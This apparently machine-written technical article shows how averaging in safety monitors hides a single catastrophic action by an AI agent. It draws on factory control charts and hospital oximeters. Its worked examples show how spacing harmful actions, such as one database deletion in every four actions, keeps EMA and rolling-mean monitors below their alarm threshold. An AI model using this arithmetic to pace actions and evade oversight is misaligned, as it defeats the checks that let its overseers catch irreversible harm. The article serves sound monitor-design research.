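# How time-averaging in safety monitors hides single catastrophic actions

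## How one action disappears in an average

A safety monitor scores another system's behaviour and raises an alarm, or blocks the behaviour, when the score passes a threshold. Factories use monitors on production lines, hospitals on patients' vital signs, and card companies on payments. AI developers use them on language models and on AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files, send messages and move money. Many of these monitors average their scores over time because single scores are noisy. But one very bad event among many ordinary ones may barely move the average, even if that event does irreversible harm.

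For an agent, a classifier or a second language model typically gives each action a score between 0 and 1, near 0 for harmless and near 1 for dangerous. Monitors sometimes flag harmless behaviour (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to flag harmful behaviour (a miss). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items missed. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

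Designers often start by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor for agents that quietly fail at their tasks, and set its threshold so that only 10% of known good runs would exceed it. Even that rate means a lot of wasted checking. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones. False alarms use up attention that real ones need, which pushes designers toward averaging.

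### Two kinds of average

The rolling mean is the plain average of the last n scores:

M = (newest score + … + score n − 1 steps back) / n

In a moving average, each new score replaces the oldest one in the window. *Single Moving Average*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, averages the prices of twelve suppliers using a window of three. The first three prices are 9, 8 and 9, so the first average is 8.667. The highest price is 13, but the three averages that include it are only 10.333, 9.667 and 11. Each value in a window of n values has a weight of 1/n, so a wider window gives each value less weight.

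The exponential moving average, or EMA, has no window. It updates a single stored number:

new average = λ × score + (1 − λ) × old average

Here λ is a fixed weight above 0 and no greater than 1. Statisticians call this average the EWMA, and some papers write α for λ. Weisstein's *Exponential Smoothing* unrolls the formula, which shows that a score j steps old keeps a weight of λ(1 − λ)^j. With λ = 0.05, the newest score counts for 5% of the average, the one before it for 4.75%, and the one before that for about 4.5%. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, the manual page of a statistics package, EMA and rolling-mean charts have the same long-run alarm limits when λ = 2/(w + 1), where w is the width of the rolling window. An EMA with λ = 0.05 is thus about as steady as a rolling mean of 39 scores.

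If the scores of harmless actions are independent and have standard deviation σ, the mean of n scores has standard deviation σ/√n. This is because the sum of n scores has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², leaving σ²/n. Averaging 200 scores therefore cuts the noise by a factor of about 14. For the EMA, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives a long-run variance of σ²λ/(2 − λ). At λ = 0.05 this is σ²/39, which cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about six. An agent's consecutive actions tend to resemble each other, so their scores are unlikely to be independent and the real reduction in noise is probably smaller.

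Averaging greatly reduces false alarms. If a scorer wrongly gives a very high score to one harmless action in 500, an alarm on every high score would interrupt about a third of harmless 200-action sessions (1 − 0.998^200). A session, also called a trajectory, is one continuous run of an agent on a task. In a 200-action mean, one such score adds less than 0.005, so almost none of these false alarms remain.

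Designers say they average scores so that a single extreme reading has little effect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to spot harmful exchanges. They averaged its output over neighbouring tokens (word fragments) because otherwise one token with a spuriously high reading could flag a whole exchange. *LEAD-Drift* (2026), a system that watches for gradual drift away from an intended state, smooths its risk score with an EMA so that passing noise has less effect on its alerts. Minitab's *Overview for EWMA Chart*, a help page for factory engineers, lists as an advantage that single low or high values do not greatly influence the chart. Lucas and Saccucci describe a "robust" version that gives extra protection against occasional outliers. Although an outlier on a production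 line may be a measurement error, an outlier in the log of an agent's actions may be the event the monitor is meant to catch.

### Two hundred actions and one catastrophe

An agent takes 200 actions in a session. Of these, 199 are harmless and score 0.02 each. The other deletes a customer database that has no backup, and the scorer correctly gives it the maximum score of 1. The alarm threshold is 0.30.

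The deletion raises the rolling mean over all 200 actions by only 0.005, to (199 × 0.02 + 1)/200, or about 0.025. An EMA with λ = 0.05 responds a little more strongly because it gives the newest action more weight. It rises to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, which is still less than a quarter of the way to the alarm.

Both averages cross the alarm threshold only after repeated catastrophic actions. After k maximum scores in a row, the EMA is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95^k, which is 0.280 for six and 0.316 for seven, so the seventh deletion sets off the alarm. Each maximum score in the window raises the rolling mean by 0.0049, so 57 of them bring it to 0.299 and the 58th takes it over the threshold.

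Both monitors can miss frequent catastrophic actions when the actions are spaced out. If every fourth action in a run of 200 is catastrophic, and all 50 get the maximum score, the EMA climbs towards a peak of 0.284, falling back a little after each one, and never reaches 0.30. The rolling mean settles at 0.265, and neither monitor raises an alarm.

A better scorer would not help, because the score already stands at its ceiling. Write b for the usual harmless score, T for the threshold and w for the weight of the newest action in the average. The highest value the average can reach after one bad action is w + (1 − w)b. A single action can trigger the alarm only if

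w ≥ (T − b)/(1 − b)

With b = 0.02 and T = 0.30, the right-hand side is 0.286. The EMA can therefore raise an alarm on one action only if λ is at least 0.286, and the rolling mean, whose weight is 1/n, can do so only if its window is three actions or fewer. These limits hold however accurate the scorer is.

*AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, uses a per-token EMA with λ = 0.3. In the worked example, that λ would raise the average to 0.314, just enough to cross the threshold. But if the scorer gave the deletion a slightly lower score of 0.95, the average would reach only 0.299, and the monitor would not flag it.

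The other fix is to lower the threshold until a single maximum score triggers an alarm, but this brings back the false alarms. The threshold for the 200-action mean would have to drop to 0.0249, and four harmless actions anywhere in the session, each scoring a mildly suspicious 0.27, would then trigger it. The threshold for the EMA would have to drop to 0.069, which five harmless actions in a row at 0.25 would exceed.

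The argument depends on the score having a ceiling. A machine part can be a hundred standard deviations too wide and a payment can be a million times the usual amount, and values that large show up even in a long average. Some classifiers average logits, the logarithm of the odds, which have no upper limit, but this hardly changes the example. A single logit reading would have to reach 57 to push the EMA over the alarm line, and a logit of 57 corresponds to a probability of harm that differs from 1 only in the twenty-fifth decimal place.

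Averaging n scores divides the noise by √n but divides the effect of a single action by n, so a single extreme score becomes harder to detect. Suppose the harmless scores vary around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The deletion's own score is almost 20 standard deviations above the usual level, but it raises the 200-action mean by only 1.4 of the mean's standard deviations, a difference that chance alone often produces. A lasting change becomes easier to detect, because averaging reduces the noise but not the change. If every score rises by 0.05, a shift that no single score would reveal, the 200-action mean rises by 14 of its standard deviations. Factory engineers adopted averaged charts to detect such small, lasting shifts.

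*AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, uses the same arithmetic to keep a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomalous outcome cuts the score by 30%. Both rules are EMA updates, with λ = 0.01 for normal outcomes and λ = 0.3 for anomalous ones. From the default starting score of 0.8, three anomalies in a row bring trust to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second and is moved to an isolated environment after the third. Every anomaly lowers the score by the same 30%, whether it is a mistyped path or a deleted database. Across 23 configurations, the number of anomalies before isolation ranged from 1 to 10. *AGENTCAP* also has a separate gate that can refuse a call outright.

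### How fast the trace fades

Suppose nobody checks the monitor when the deletion happens. The deletion raises the EMA 0.049 above its usual level, and each harmless action after that multiplies the excess by 0.95, so it halves about every 14 actions. After 50 actions the average is 0.024, and after 100 it is 0.020, the same as before the deletion to three decimals. The rolling mean stays slightly raised by a constant amount until the deletion leaves the window, then drops back in one step.

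Some designers specify the half-life in seconds rather than actions, so the number of actions it covers depends on how fast the agent works. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recorded sessions of a coding agent through a monitor whose internal score rises with signs of trouble and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. This score is a leaky accumulator, which is similar to an EMA. Modgil varied only the time between actions. At one second, the score crossed the alarm threshold in all 20 sessions and stayed above it for the rest of each. At 60 seconds it crossed in one session, and at 150 seconds or more in none. A comparison monitor that counted in actions gave identical alarms at every speed. The intervals in this experiment were artificial. In five live runs with a small, fast model, Modgil measured a median of 1.5 seconds between actions, and slower models or human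 approvals would lengthen that. A monitor may therefore behave differently when its half-life in seconds is copied from one deployment to another.

### Dilution and delay

An average can cause two separate failures, dilution and delay. Dilution is the loss of one high score among many low ones, so the monitor raises no alarm. Delay is the time between a harmful action and the monitor's response to it. In the run of seven deletions, the EMA raises its alarm only at the seventh deletion, when six databases are already gone. If the monitor scores actions only after they have run, the seventh database is gone as well.

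Scoring each action separately instead of averaging fixes dilution but may not fix delay. The monitor will detect the score of 1, but if it gets that score a minute after the deletion, the alarm is too late to prevent it. The time available can be very short, as when one coding agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Detection can also take much longer than it should. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, and Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake.

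The value of a late alarm depends on the kind of harm. The exposure at Meta lasted two hours, so an alarm after five minutes would have cut most of it short. A transfer to the wrong account is complete immediately, so a late alarm cannot stop it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, therefore makes reversibility one of three factors that determine how strong failure detection has to be, along with the stakes of an agent's actions and the range of things it can do. It gives financial transfers and the deletion of records as examples of irreversible outcomes.

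Per-action review means that a program or a person judges each action separately, regardless of the running average, which removes dilution. A blocking check is a per-action review that finishes before the action runs and can stop it, so it also removes delay. However, the agent has to wait for a blocking check, and any verdict on one action rests on a single reading from the scorer, including the noise that the average was meant to suppress.

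### Five designs under one name

Engineers use "aggregation" for almost any way of turning many scores or events into one decision. The term covers at least five designs, and the deleted database affects the decision very differently in each.

Averaging can hide catastrophic harm outside monitors too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on twelve measures and combines most of them into an overall score. It leaves safety out of that score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look good. The score averages across qualities rather than across time, but the same objection applies.

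The maximum rule scores a sequence by its highest single step score. In the worked example it gives 1, and the alarm fires at the deletion. Naagarajan and Streif score their runs this way, reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. In their own comparison, the maximum was not the best rule on most of their datasets. This counts less against using it to detect catastrophes, because only 66 of the 596 failed runs in their main collection contained a step that put the goal out of reach. In the rest the agent had given up, which need not produce a spike. The maximum's weakness is that one stray high score is enough to cause a false alarm, which averaging was meant to prevent.

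A compromise between these two is to average only the K highest scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies this to short windows of text and notes that an alarm then effectively requires at least K suspicious windows. That requirement is sensible for text, where a harmful answer usually runs over many sentences. But a deletion is a single event, so if K is well above 1, averaging again hides its high score.

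If a monitor keeps a running sum or count, harmless actions don't dilute a high score. A sum with a threshold of 0.30 would be useless in the example, since 15 harmless actions at 0.02 already reach it. A designer might instead choose 4.5, which is above the 4.0 that 200 harmless actions produce. If the deletion is then action number 100, it brings the sum to only 2.98. The sum reaches 4.5 at action 176, so the alarm comes 76 actions late. *TRACE* (2026), a detector of harmful text, uses a cumulative risk that can only rise as the text goes on, and compares this measure with a rival detector, Kelp, which takes the running maximum.

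Counting harmful events can also hide a single catastrophic action. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a monitor stops a language model's reply once it has counted k harmful tokens. A larger k produces fewer false alarms but more misses. If the same rule were applied to actions, any k above 1 would let the one deletion through. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, counts recent high-risk events, over the last 300 seconds in its test set-up, but handles the gravest cases separately. It rates a high-danger tool aimed at a credential or a system file "Critical" before computing any combined score.

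In whole-sequence review, a reviewer, usually a language model, reads all of a session's actions and judges them as a whole. It does not average scores, so the arithmetic above does not apply. The reviewer can notice the deletion on line 140 of the log, or a plan that no single line reveals, but it can also misread a long log. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on a bank-transfer task. Once the record exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Naagarajan and Streif had a language model judge whether whole runs had failed, and it called 99% of them failures. Ranking the runs by its confidence instead did no better than chance. Their study measured task success rather than danger, so the result applies only partly to safety monitors. A reviewer that waits for the complete session also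 cannot stop an action partway through it.

The remaining design uses the session history to judge one action. *HARDE* (2026) gives a language model the user's request, the session so far and the agent's next proposed tool call. The model outputs "allow" or "block" and a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Earlier actions can affect the verdict. For example, uploading a file is more suspicious if the agent has just opened a list of passwords. But the score rates only the proposed action and is not averaged with low scores from earlier harmless ones.

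A running total can work in this way too. *RATION* (2026), which controls agents' access to tools, checks whether each proposed call breaks a rule for single calls and whether it would push an accumulated quantity over its limit. Both checks happen before the call runs, so using a total adds no delay here. Explicit limits block the call. Softer behavioural thresholds only make the agent reconsider, and after each such interruption the threshold rises to 1.5 times its previous value. After three of these warnings, the threshold is more than three times its original value.

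## Factory control charts: sudden jumps and slow drifts

Factory engineers faced the choice between single readings and averages long before AI developers did. A machine that fills bottles or drills holes never produces the same result twice, so an engineer must distinguish ordinary variation from signs of a fault. A bad batch of material may throw one reading far off, and a worn tool may shift every later reading slightly. The Shewhart chart judges each reading alone and is good at detecting large jumps, while the CUSUM and EMA charts combine readings over time and are good at detecting small, lasting shifts.

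### Judging each reading alone

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924. An engineer measures the process while it runs well to learn its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chart has a centre line at μ and limits at μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ, and any reading outside the limits raises an alarm. Once the limits are set, earlier readings don't affect whether a new reading raises an alarm.

If the readings follow a normal distribution, chance alone puts a reading above the upper three-sigma limit with probability 0.00135, and outside either limit with probability 0.0027. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls the customary risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and says the choice depends on how many needless investigations a factory's managers will tolerate. But for counts that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, which has a long tail on the high side, NIST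 puts the chance of a false alarm at the upper limit at 0.009. An agent's danger scores probably have a similar shape, with most harmless actions near 0 and a few much higher, so a three-sigma limit would produce more false alarms than the normal distribution suggests.

Engineers compare charts by their average run length (ARL), the average number of readings before an alarm. The ARL should be long while the process runs well and short once something goes wrong. If every reading independently has the same chance p of raising an alarm, the ARL is 1/p, so a three-sigma Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations from the new mean, p rises to 0.0228, and the ARL falls to 44 readings.

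An ARL of 370 is too short for many agents. Their monitors need to flag only high scores, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to 0.00135 per action, but a harmless session of 200 actions still has a 24% chance of being interrupted.

### Adding up small deviations

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It converts each reading x into y = (x − μ)/σ, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and updates a running sum:

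new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. A second sum, built the same way with the sign of y reversed, detects falls. Because of the constant k, the sum drifts back towards zero under ordinary noise, so only a run of high readings, or one very high reading, can build it up.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that k = δ/2 is the best choice for detecting a shift of δ standard deviations. The logarithm of the ratio between the normal density of y with mean δ and the density with mean 0 measures how strongly a reading y favours a shift. It equals δy − δ²/2, or δ(y − δ/2). Adding y − k at each step, with k = δ/2, therefore adds up the evidence for a shift, apart from the constant factor δ. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero keeps readings from before the shift from counting against it.

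In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, Lawson simulates a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises to about 56.5. None of the fifteen readings crosses the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65, and the highest, 60.7, comes before the shift. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 is at 0.14 after the seventh reading. The next five readings raise it to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so it exceeds h and triggers the alarm at the twelfth reading.

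S. W. Roberts proposed the EMA chart in 1959. It plots the exponential moving average of the readings, starting from μ, and raises an alarm when the average leaves the limits

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

The square root times σ is the long-run standard deviation of the average, and L is the number of these standard deviations the average can move from the center line before the chart signals. When λ = 1, the average equals the newest reading, and the chart becomes a Shewhart chart.

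Lucas and Saccucci calculated run lengths for both averaged charts and the Shewhart chart. In the table below, all charts start at their centre line or at zero. The Shewhart limits are 3.09σ, slightly wider than usual, so that its false alarm rate matches that of the EMA charts. The CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, has slightly more frequent false alarms.

| Lasting shift | Shewhart | EMA, λ = 0.2 | EMA, λ = 0.1 | EMA, λ = 0.05 | CUSUM |
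|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 201 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 38.0 |
| 1σ | 54.6 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 7.26 | 3.74 | 4.36 | 5.23 | 4.01 |
| 3σ | 2.15 | 2.38 | 2.87 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| 4σ | 1.22 | 1.86 | 2.19 | 2.69 | 2.01 |
| 5σ | 1.03 | 1.48 | 1.94 | 2.16 | 1.69 |

The EMA with λ = 0.05 detects a shift of half a standard deviation seven times as fast as the Shewhart chart does. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the Shewhart chart is the fastest in the table. The best λ rises with the size of the shift. At this rate of false alarms, Lucas and Saccucci recommend 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, about 0.36 for two and between 0.82 and 0.95 for four.

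A designer who doesn't know the size of the shift can choose an intermediate λ as a compromise. In Lawson's figures, an EMA with λ = 0.4 and the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma Shewhart chart detects a lasting 1σ shift in 12.7 readings on average, compared with 43.9 for the Shewhart chart. It detects a lasting 5σ shift in 1.10 readings, compared with 1.02.

The plain rolling mean detects shifts of every size more slowly than the EMA, according to *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021), which compared charts of matched design.

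The standard *Control charts*, in its part on EMA charts, lists safety risks among the conditions that make such a chart worthwhile. Because EMA charts are meant to detect small or moderate shifts, this is sound advice when such a shift becomes dangerous if it continues, but poor advice when the danger is a single event.

### The height of one reading

All the run lengths in the table assume that the shift lasts until the alarm. Suppose instead that one reading arrives x standard deviations above the mean and the process then returns to normal. If the EMA stood at its centre line, the reading moves it by λxσ. The average reaches its limit when λx = L√(λ/(2 − λ)), which gives

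x = L/√(λ(2 − λ))

When an EWMA chart with L = 3 is at its target, a single reading must deviate by 5.0 standard deviations to trigger an alarm at λ = 0.2, 6.9 at λ = 0.1 and 9.6 at λ = 0.05. A Shewhart chart signals at 3 standard deviations. A CUSUM chart that is at zero signals at h + k, which is 5.5 for the usual settings.

For a rolling mean of n readings, the corresponding height is L√n. A rolling mean of 39 readings is about as steady as an EMA with λ = 0.05, but it gives the newest reading only about half the weight, so that reading must be almost twice as high as with the EMA, at 18.7 standard deviations.

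The same arithmetic explains the run length of 2.16 in the table's last row. That chart uses L = 2.615, so a single reading must be 8.4σ high to trigger an alarm from the centre line. After a lasting shift of 5σ, the first reading almost never triggers one, but the second brings the average over the limit about 84% of the time, and the third nearly always does. The averaged chart therefore detects a lasting 5σ shift about one reading later than the Shewhart chart. The difference is much larger when the fault affects only one reading, because no second high reading follows. The Shewhart chart raises an alarm at that reading 97% of the time, and the EMA, starting from its centre line, does so less than once in 2,000.

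A single large enough reading can still push the average over the limit. If the harmless scores in the deleted-database example have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, an EMA chart with λ = 0.05 and L = 3 would have an upper limit of 0.044, and the deletion would raise the average to 0.069. The monitor in the example missed the deletion because its designer had set the threshold at 0.30, far above what noise alone would require. However, a few mildly suspicious harmless actions in a row would also push the average above 0.044.

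This remedy fails when the harmless scores vary more. If they have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the highest possible score is only six standard deviations above the mean. The deletion raises the EMA to 0.145, which is below the limit of 0.172, so there is no alarm. A three-sigma limit on each action would be 0.55 and would easily detect the deletion. A 200-action rolling mean with L = 3 would miss the deletion in both cases, because a single action would have to score 42 standard deviations above the mean to trigger an alarm.

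### Inertia and the extra limit

An EMA may also start from the wrong side. If recent readings happened to be low, a high reading first has to bring the average back to the centre before it can push it towards the upper limit. Engineers call this inertia. In the worst case the average stands at its lower limit, and a single reading must reach

x = L√((2 − λ)/λ)

to raise an alarm at once. With L = 3, that is 9.0 standard deviations at λ = 0.2, 13.1 at λ = 0.1 and 18.7 at λ = 0.05. Inertia of this kind doesn't affect the upper CUSUM, because the sum never falls below zero. It needs at most 5.5 standard deviations, whatever came before.

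The effect is smaller for lasting shifts. Lucas and Saccucci found that, on a chart with λ = 0.133, the worst starting point raised the average number of readings needed to detect a 1σ shift from 9.8 to 13.3, and a 5σ shift from 1.7 to 2.7. They thought the worst case highly unlikely, since the chart's average would have to be near one limit just as the process shifted towards the other. The effect matters even less for an agent whose harmless actions score 0.02, because the average cannot fall below zero and so can start at most 0.02 below its usual level. If ordinary actions score higher, say 0.3, a long run of very bland actions could pull the average further below its usual level and delay detection more.

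The standard fix is to add a Shewhart limit on individual readings alongside the average. The chart then signals an alarm if the average leaves its own limits or if the newest reading alone is extreme. James Lucas proposed this for the CUSUM in 1982, and Lucas and Saccucci extended it to the EMA. For an EMA chart with an average run length of 500, they suggest setting the added limits at 4.0 to 4.5σ, wider than on a normal Shewhart chart, to avoid too many extra false alarms.

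Adding 4σ limits on single readings to the EMA chart causes few extra false alarms. With normal noise, a reading falls outside 4σ about once in 15,800 readings. Combined with the EMA's one false alarm in 500, this shortens the ARL only to about 485. Limits at 3σ would shorten it to about 213, more than doubling the false alarms. With the 4σ limits, the chart with λ = 0.05 raises an alarm on a single reading of 4 standard deviations instead of 8.4.

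If the scores are normally distributed, raising the per-action limit from 3σ to 4σ for the agent with 200 actions a session cuts the share of harmless sessions interrupted from 24% to 0.6%. But the scores may not be normal. If the scorer gives one harmless action in 500 a very high score, that action crosses both limits, and about a third of harmless sessions still end in an alarm.

Lucas and Saccucci advise against the combined chart for processes that produce occasional outliers, and offer a robust EMA instead. It leaves a single reading outside limits of about 4σ out of the average, and raises an alarm only if two such readings come in a row. Applied to the agent, this rule would discard the deletion's score, so the average would not rise. They recommend the robust EMA only where outliers are known to exist, for example in difficult chemical analyses, and warn that outliers are a sign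 of quality problems.

Engineers also make charts more sensitive for a short time after an alarm, in case the repair didn't work. They can restart a CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. Lawson reports that this cuts the average wait to detect a 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. If the first reading after such a restart is 3σ, it is enough to reach the limit, as on a Shewhart chart. The extra sensitivity soon fades if readings are normal.

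All these limits depend on an estimate of σ. If an engineer underestimates it, the limits are too narrow and false alarms increase. In Lawson's example, the estimate comes from 100 readings. To be 90% sure of an ARL of at least 465, the engineer must then set L to 3.384 instead of 2.938 on an EMA chart with λ = 0.2. This raises the single reading needed to trigger an alarm from 4.9 to 5.6 standard deviations, so uncertainty about harmless behaviour makes the chart less sensitive to one harmful event.

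### Events that end before the alarm

*Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) defines a transient change as a switch from the usual distribution to another and then back. The deletion is a transient change that lasts one reading.

For lasting shifts, the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay among all rules with an ARL of at least γ when nothing is wrong, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets out. But average delay is a poor measure for transients. A late alarm about a worn tool can still help because the tool is still making bad parts, whereas an alarm that comes after a transient has ended may be too late to prevent any harm.

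Research on transients therefore has a different goal. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), which deals with satellite navigation, fixes the longest permitted delay, counts any later alarm as a miss, and aims to minimize the worst-case probability of a miss. Instead of requiring a long ARL, the designer limits the probability of a false alarm within any interval of a given length, which is easier to use when safety is at stake.

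Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov studied rules of this kind in 2017. For a CUSUM restricted to a recent window and events of known duration, they derived a lower bound on the probability of detection and an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm, according to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022). The later paper describes the false-alarm bound as more important in practice, especially in security work, where a designer may have to guarantee a maximum error rate.

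Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, allow several separate transients with unknown starting times and durations. Their rule maximises the probability of an alarm within a fixed number of readings after a change begins, subject to the usual constraint on the ARL. It combines the evidence for every possible starting time within the most recent window and ignores older readings. If the alarm has to come at the reading where the change begins, the window shrinks to that one reading and the rule does no averaging over time.

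A bound in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* shows how much evidence one reading has to supply. Suppose the CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, the logarithms of how much likelier each reading is under harmful behaviour than under harmless behaviour. The probability of any false alarm in n readings is then at most (n + 1)e^(−h). To keep it below α, it is enough to set

h = ln((n + 1)/α)

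For a session of 200 actions and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the alarm threshold h is 8.3. One action can raise an alarm from zero only if its score is about 4,000 times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one. If a scorer gives its top score to one harmless action in 500, the ratio can't exceed 500, and the logarithm of 500 is 6.2, which is below the threshold.

The bound is conservative, and a lower threshold might also meet the 5% target with some scorers. A lower threshold would not help with this scorer, because treating every top score as an alarm interrupts a third of harmless sessions. When averaging causes a miss, a more accurate scorer may make no difference, as the deletion example showed. Once the monitor judges actions separately, the scorer's accuracy limits how well the monitor can perform.

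### Matching the window to the event

Averaging can make a longer event easier to detect. Suppose an event raises d consecutive readings by δ standard deviations each, and a monitor takes the rolling mean of n readings. If a single reading has standard deviation σ, the mean has standard deviation σ/√n. When the window is no longer than the event, all n readings can fall within the event, and the mean rises by δ√n of its own standard deviations. When the window is longer, only d of its n readings are high, and the rise is δd/√n. The rise grows with n until n = d and then shrinks, so the best window is as long as the event.

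If an event raises 25 consecutive readings by one standard deviation each, the average over a 25-reading window rises by 5 of its own standard deviations. A 100-reading window gives a rise of 2.5, because three quarters of its readings are ordinary noise. A window of about 6 readings also gives 2.5, because it covers only about a quarter of the raised readings.

*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) reports that a rolling mean whose window matches the event's length performs as well on worst-case misses as the best windowed CUSUM, in the limit where false alarms become very rare. The difficulty is choosing the window, because an agent may delete a database in one action or leak it over fifty, and no single window suits both.

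One answer is to run several windows together, for example of 1, 4, 16 and 64 readings. The window of one reading is a Shewhart limit. Any event from 1 to 128 readings long is within a factor of two of some window's length, so that window keeps at least 71% of the best possible signal. Four windows have more chances to raise false alarms than one, but giving each a quarter of the false alarms allowed at 3σ raises its limit only to about 3.4σ.

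### When the mean beats the maximum

An agent's harmful actions might be scattered through a session, so the high scores need not come in a row. The designer of a monitor that reviews the session at the end has to choose how to combine its scores. Suppose there are N scores with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, and harm raises one of them by δσ. The mean then rises by δσ/N, and its noise has standard deviation σ/√N. The rise is therefore δ/√N standard deviations, so δ must be about as large as √N to move the mean by one standard deviation.

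A raised score stands out in the maximum only if it exceeds the highest of the harmless scores. The chance that a normal score lies more than t standard deviations above its mean shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), so about one of N scores reaches the height where N × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N). The threshold for δ is roughly this value. For N = 1,000, the threshold is about 32 for the mean and 3.7 for the maximum. Multiplying N by 100 makes the mean's threshold ten times larger but raises the maximum's only to 4.8.

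If harm raises k of the scores, the mean's signal grows to kδ/√N, so the rise each score needs falls to about √N/k. The maximum improves more slowly as k grows because it uses only the highest score. Additional raised scores help it only by giving noise more chances to lift one of them over the threshold. The next table gives the rise, in standard deviations, that each rule needs for an even chance of detection among 1,000 scores at a 5% false-alarm rate.

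| Scores raised | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In a 1,000-action session, the maximum and the mean perform equally well when about 27 scores are raised, which is close to √1,000, or 32. In a 200-action session, they are equal at about a dozen. Below that number of harmful actions the maximum detects weaker signals, and above it the mean does. For a single catastrophic action among 1,000, the mean needs a signal more than ten times as strong as the maximum does.

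Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a third rule for signals that affect only a small share of the readings. Higher criticism counts the readings above each of many cut-offs and looks for the cut-off where the count is most surprisingly large. It can respond to a handful of moderately high readings, none of which would stand out alone. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) compared such rules for regression and also found that averaging is no longer the best choice when fewer than about √N effects are real.

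These comparisons assume normally distributed noise, and departures from that assumption affect the maximum more than the mean. If one harmless action in 500 gets the top score, 86% of harmless sets of 1,000 actions contain at least one top score, and a real catastrophe cannot raise their maximum any further. The mean hardly changes with a few false top scores, but it hardly changes with a catastrophe either. How often a scorer makes such errors has to be measured, so researchers have tested both rules on language models.

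## Hospital alarms: averaging time and missed events

Researchers can directly measure how averaging affects a hospital alarm by replaying one patient's recorded signal at several averaging settings. Most of this work concerns the pulse oximeter, a sensor that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors call a fall in oxygen below a chosen level a desaturation. Preterm infants often stop breathing for a few seconds, and some have dozens of desaturations an hour.

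### How an oximeter produces a reading

The sensor shines red and infrared light through a finger or a foot. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it holds oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes arterial blood into the tissue, so the part of the absorption that varies with the pulse comes from that blood. The device compares the two pulsing signals to calculate SpO2, an estimate of the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen.

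An oximeter could show a new value at every heartbeat, but this would set off alarms constantly, because movement makes the signal unstable and tends to produce falsely low values (Vagedes, Bialkowski and colleagues, *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates*, 2014). Manufacturers instead let staff choose an averaging time, often between 2 and 16 seconds. Many neonatal units choose a long one to reduce alarms, according to the review *Apnea of Prematurity and Oxidative Stress* (2024). *Averaging Times for Pulse Oximeter Measurements* (2024), a survey of papers in sleep-medicine journals, found that most didn't report their averaging time and none explained the choice.

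### The same infants at different settings

In *Averaging time, desaturation level, duration and extent*, Vagedes, Poets and Dietz (2013) recorded 15 preterm infants for 168 hours and recalculated their readings from the raw light signal at seven averaging times. With a 3-second average, blood oxygen saturation (SpO2) fell below 80% 1,958 times. With a 16-second average, the same recordings showed 339 drops, 83% fewer. The lowest readings were also higher at 16 seconds, and the longest drops appeared to last longer.

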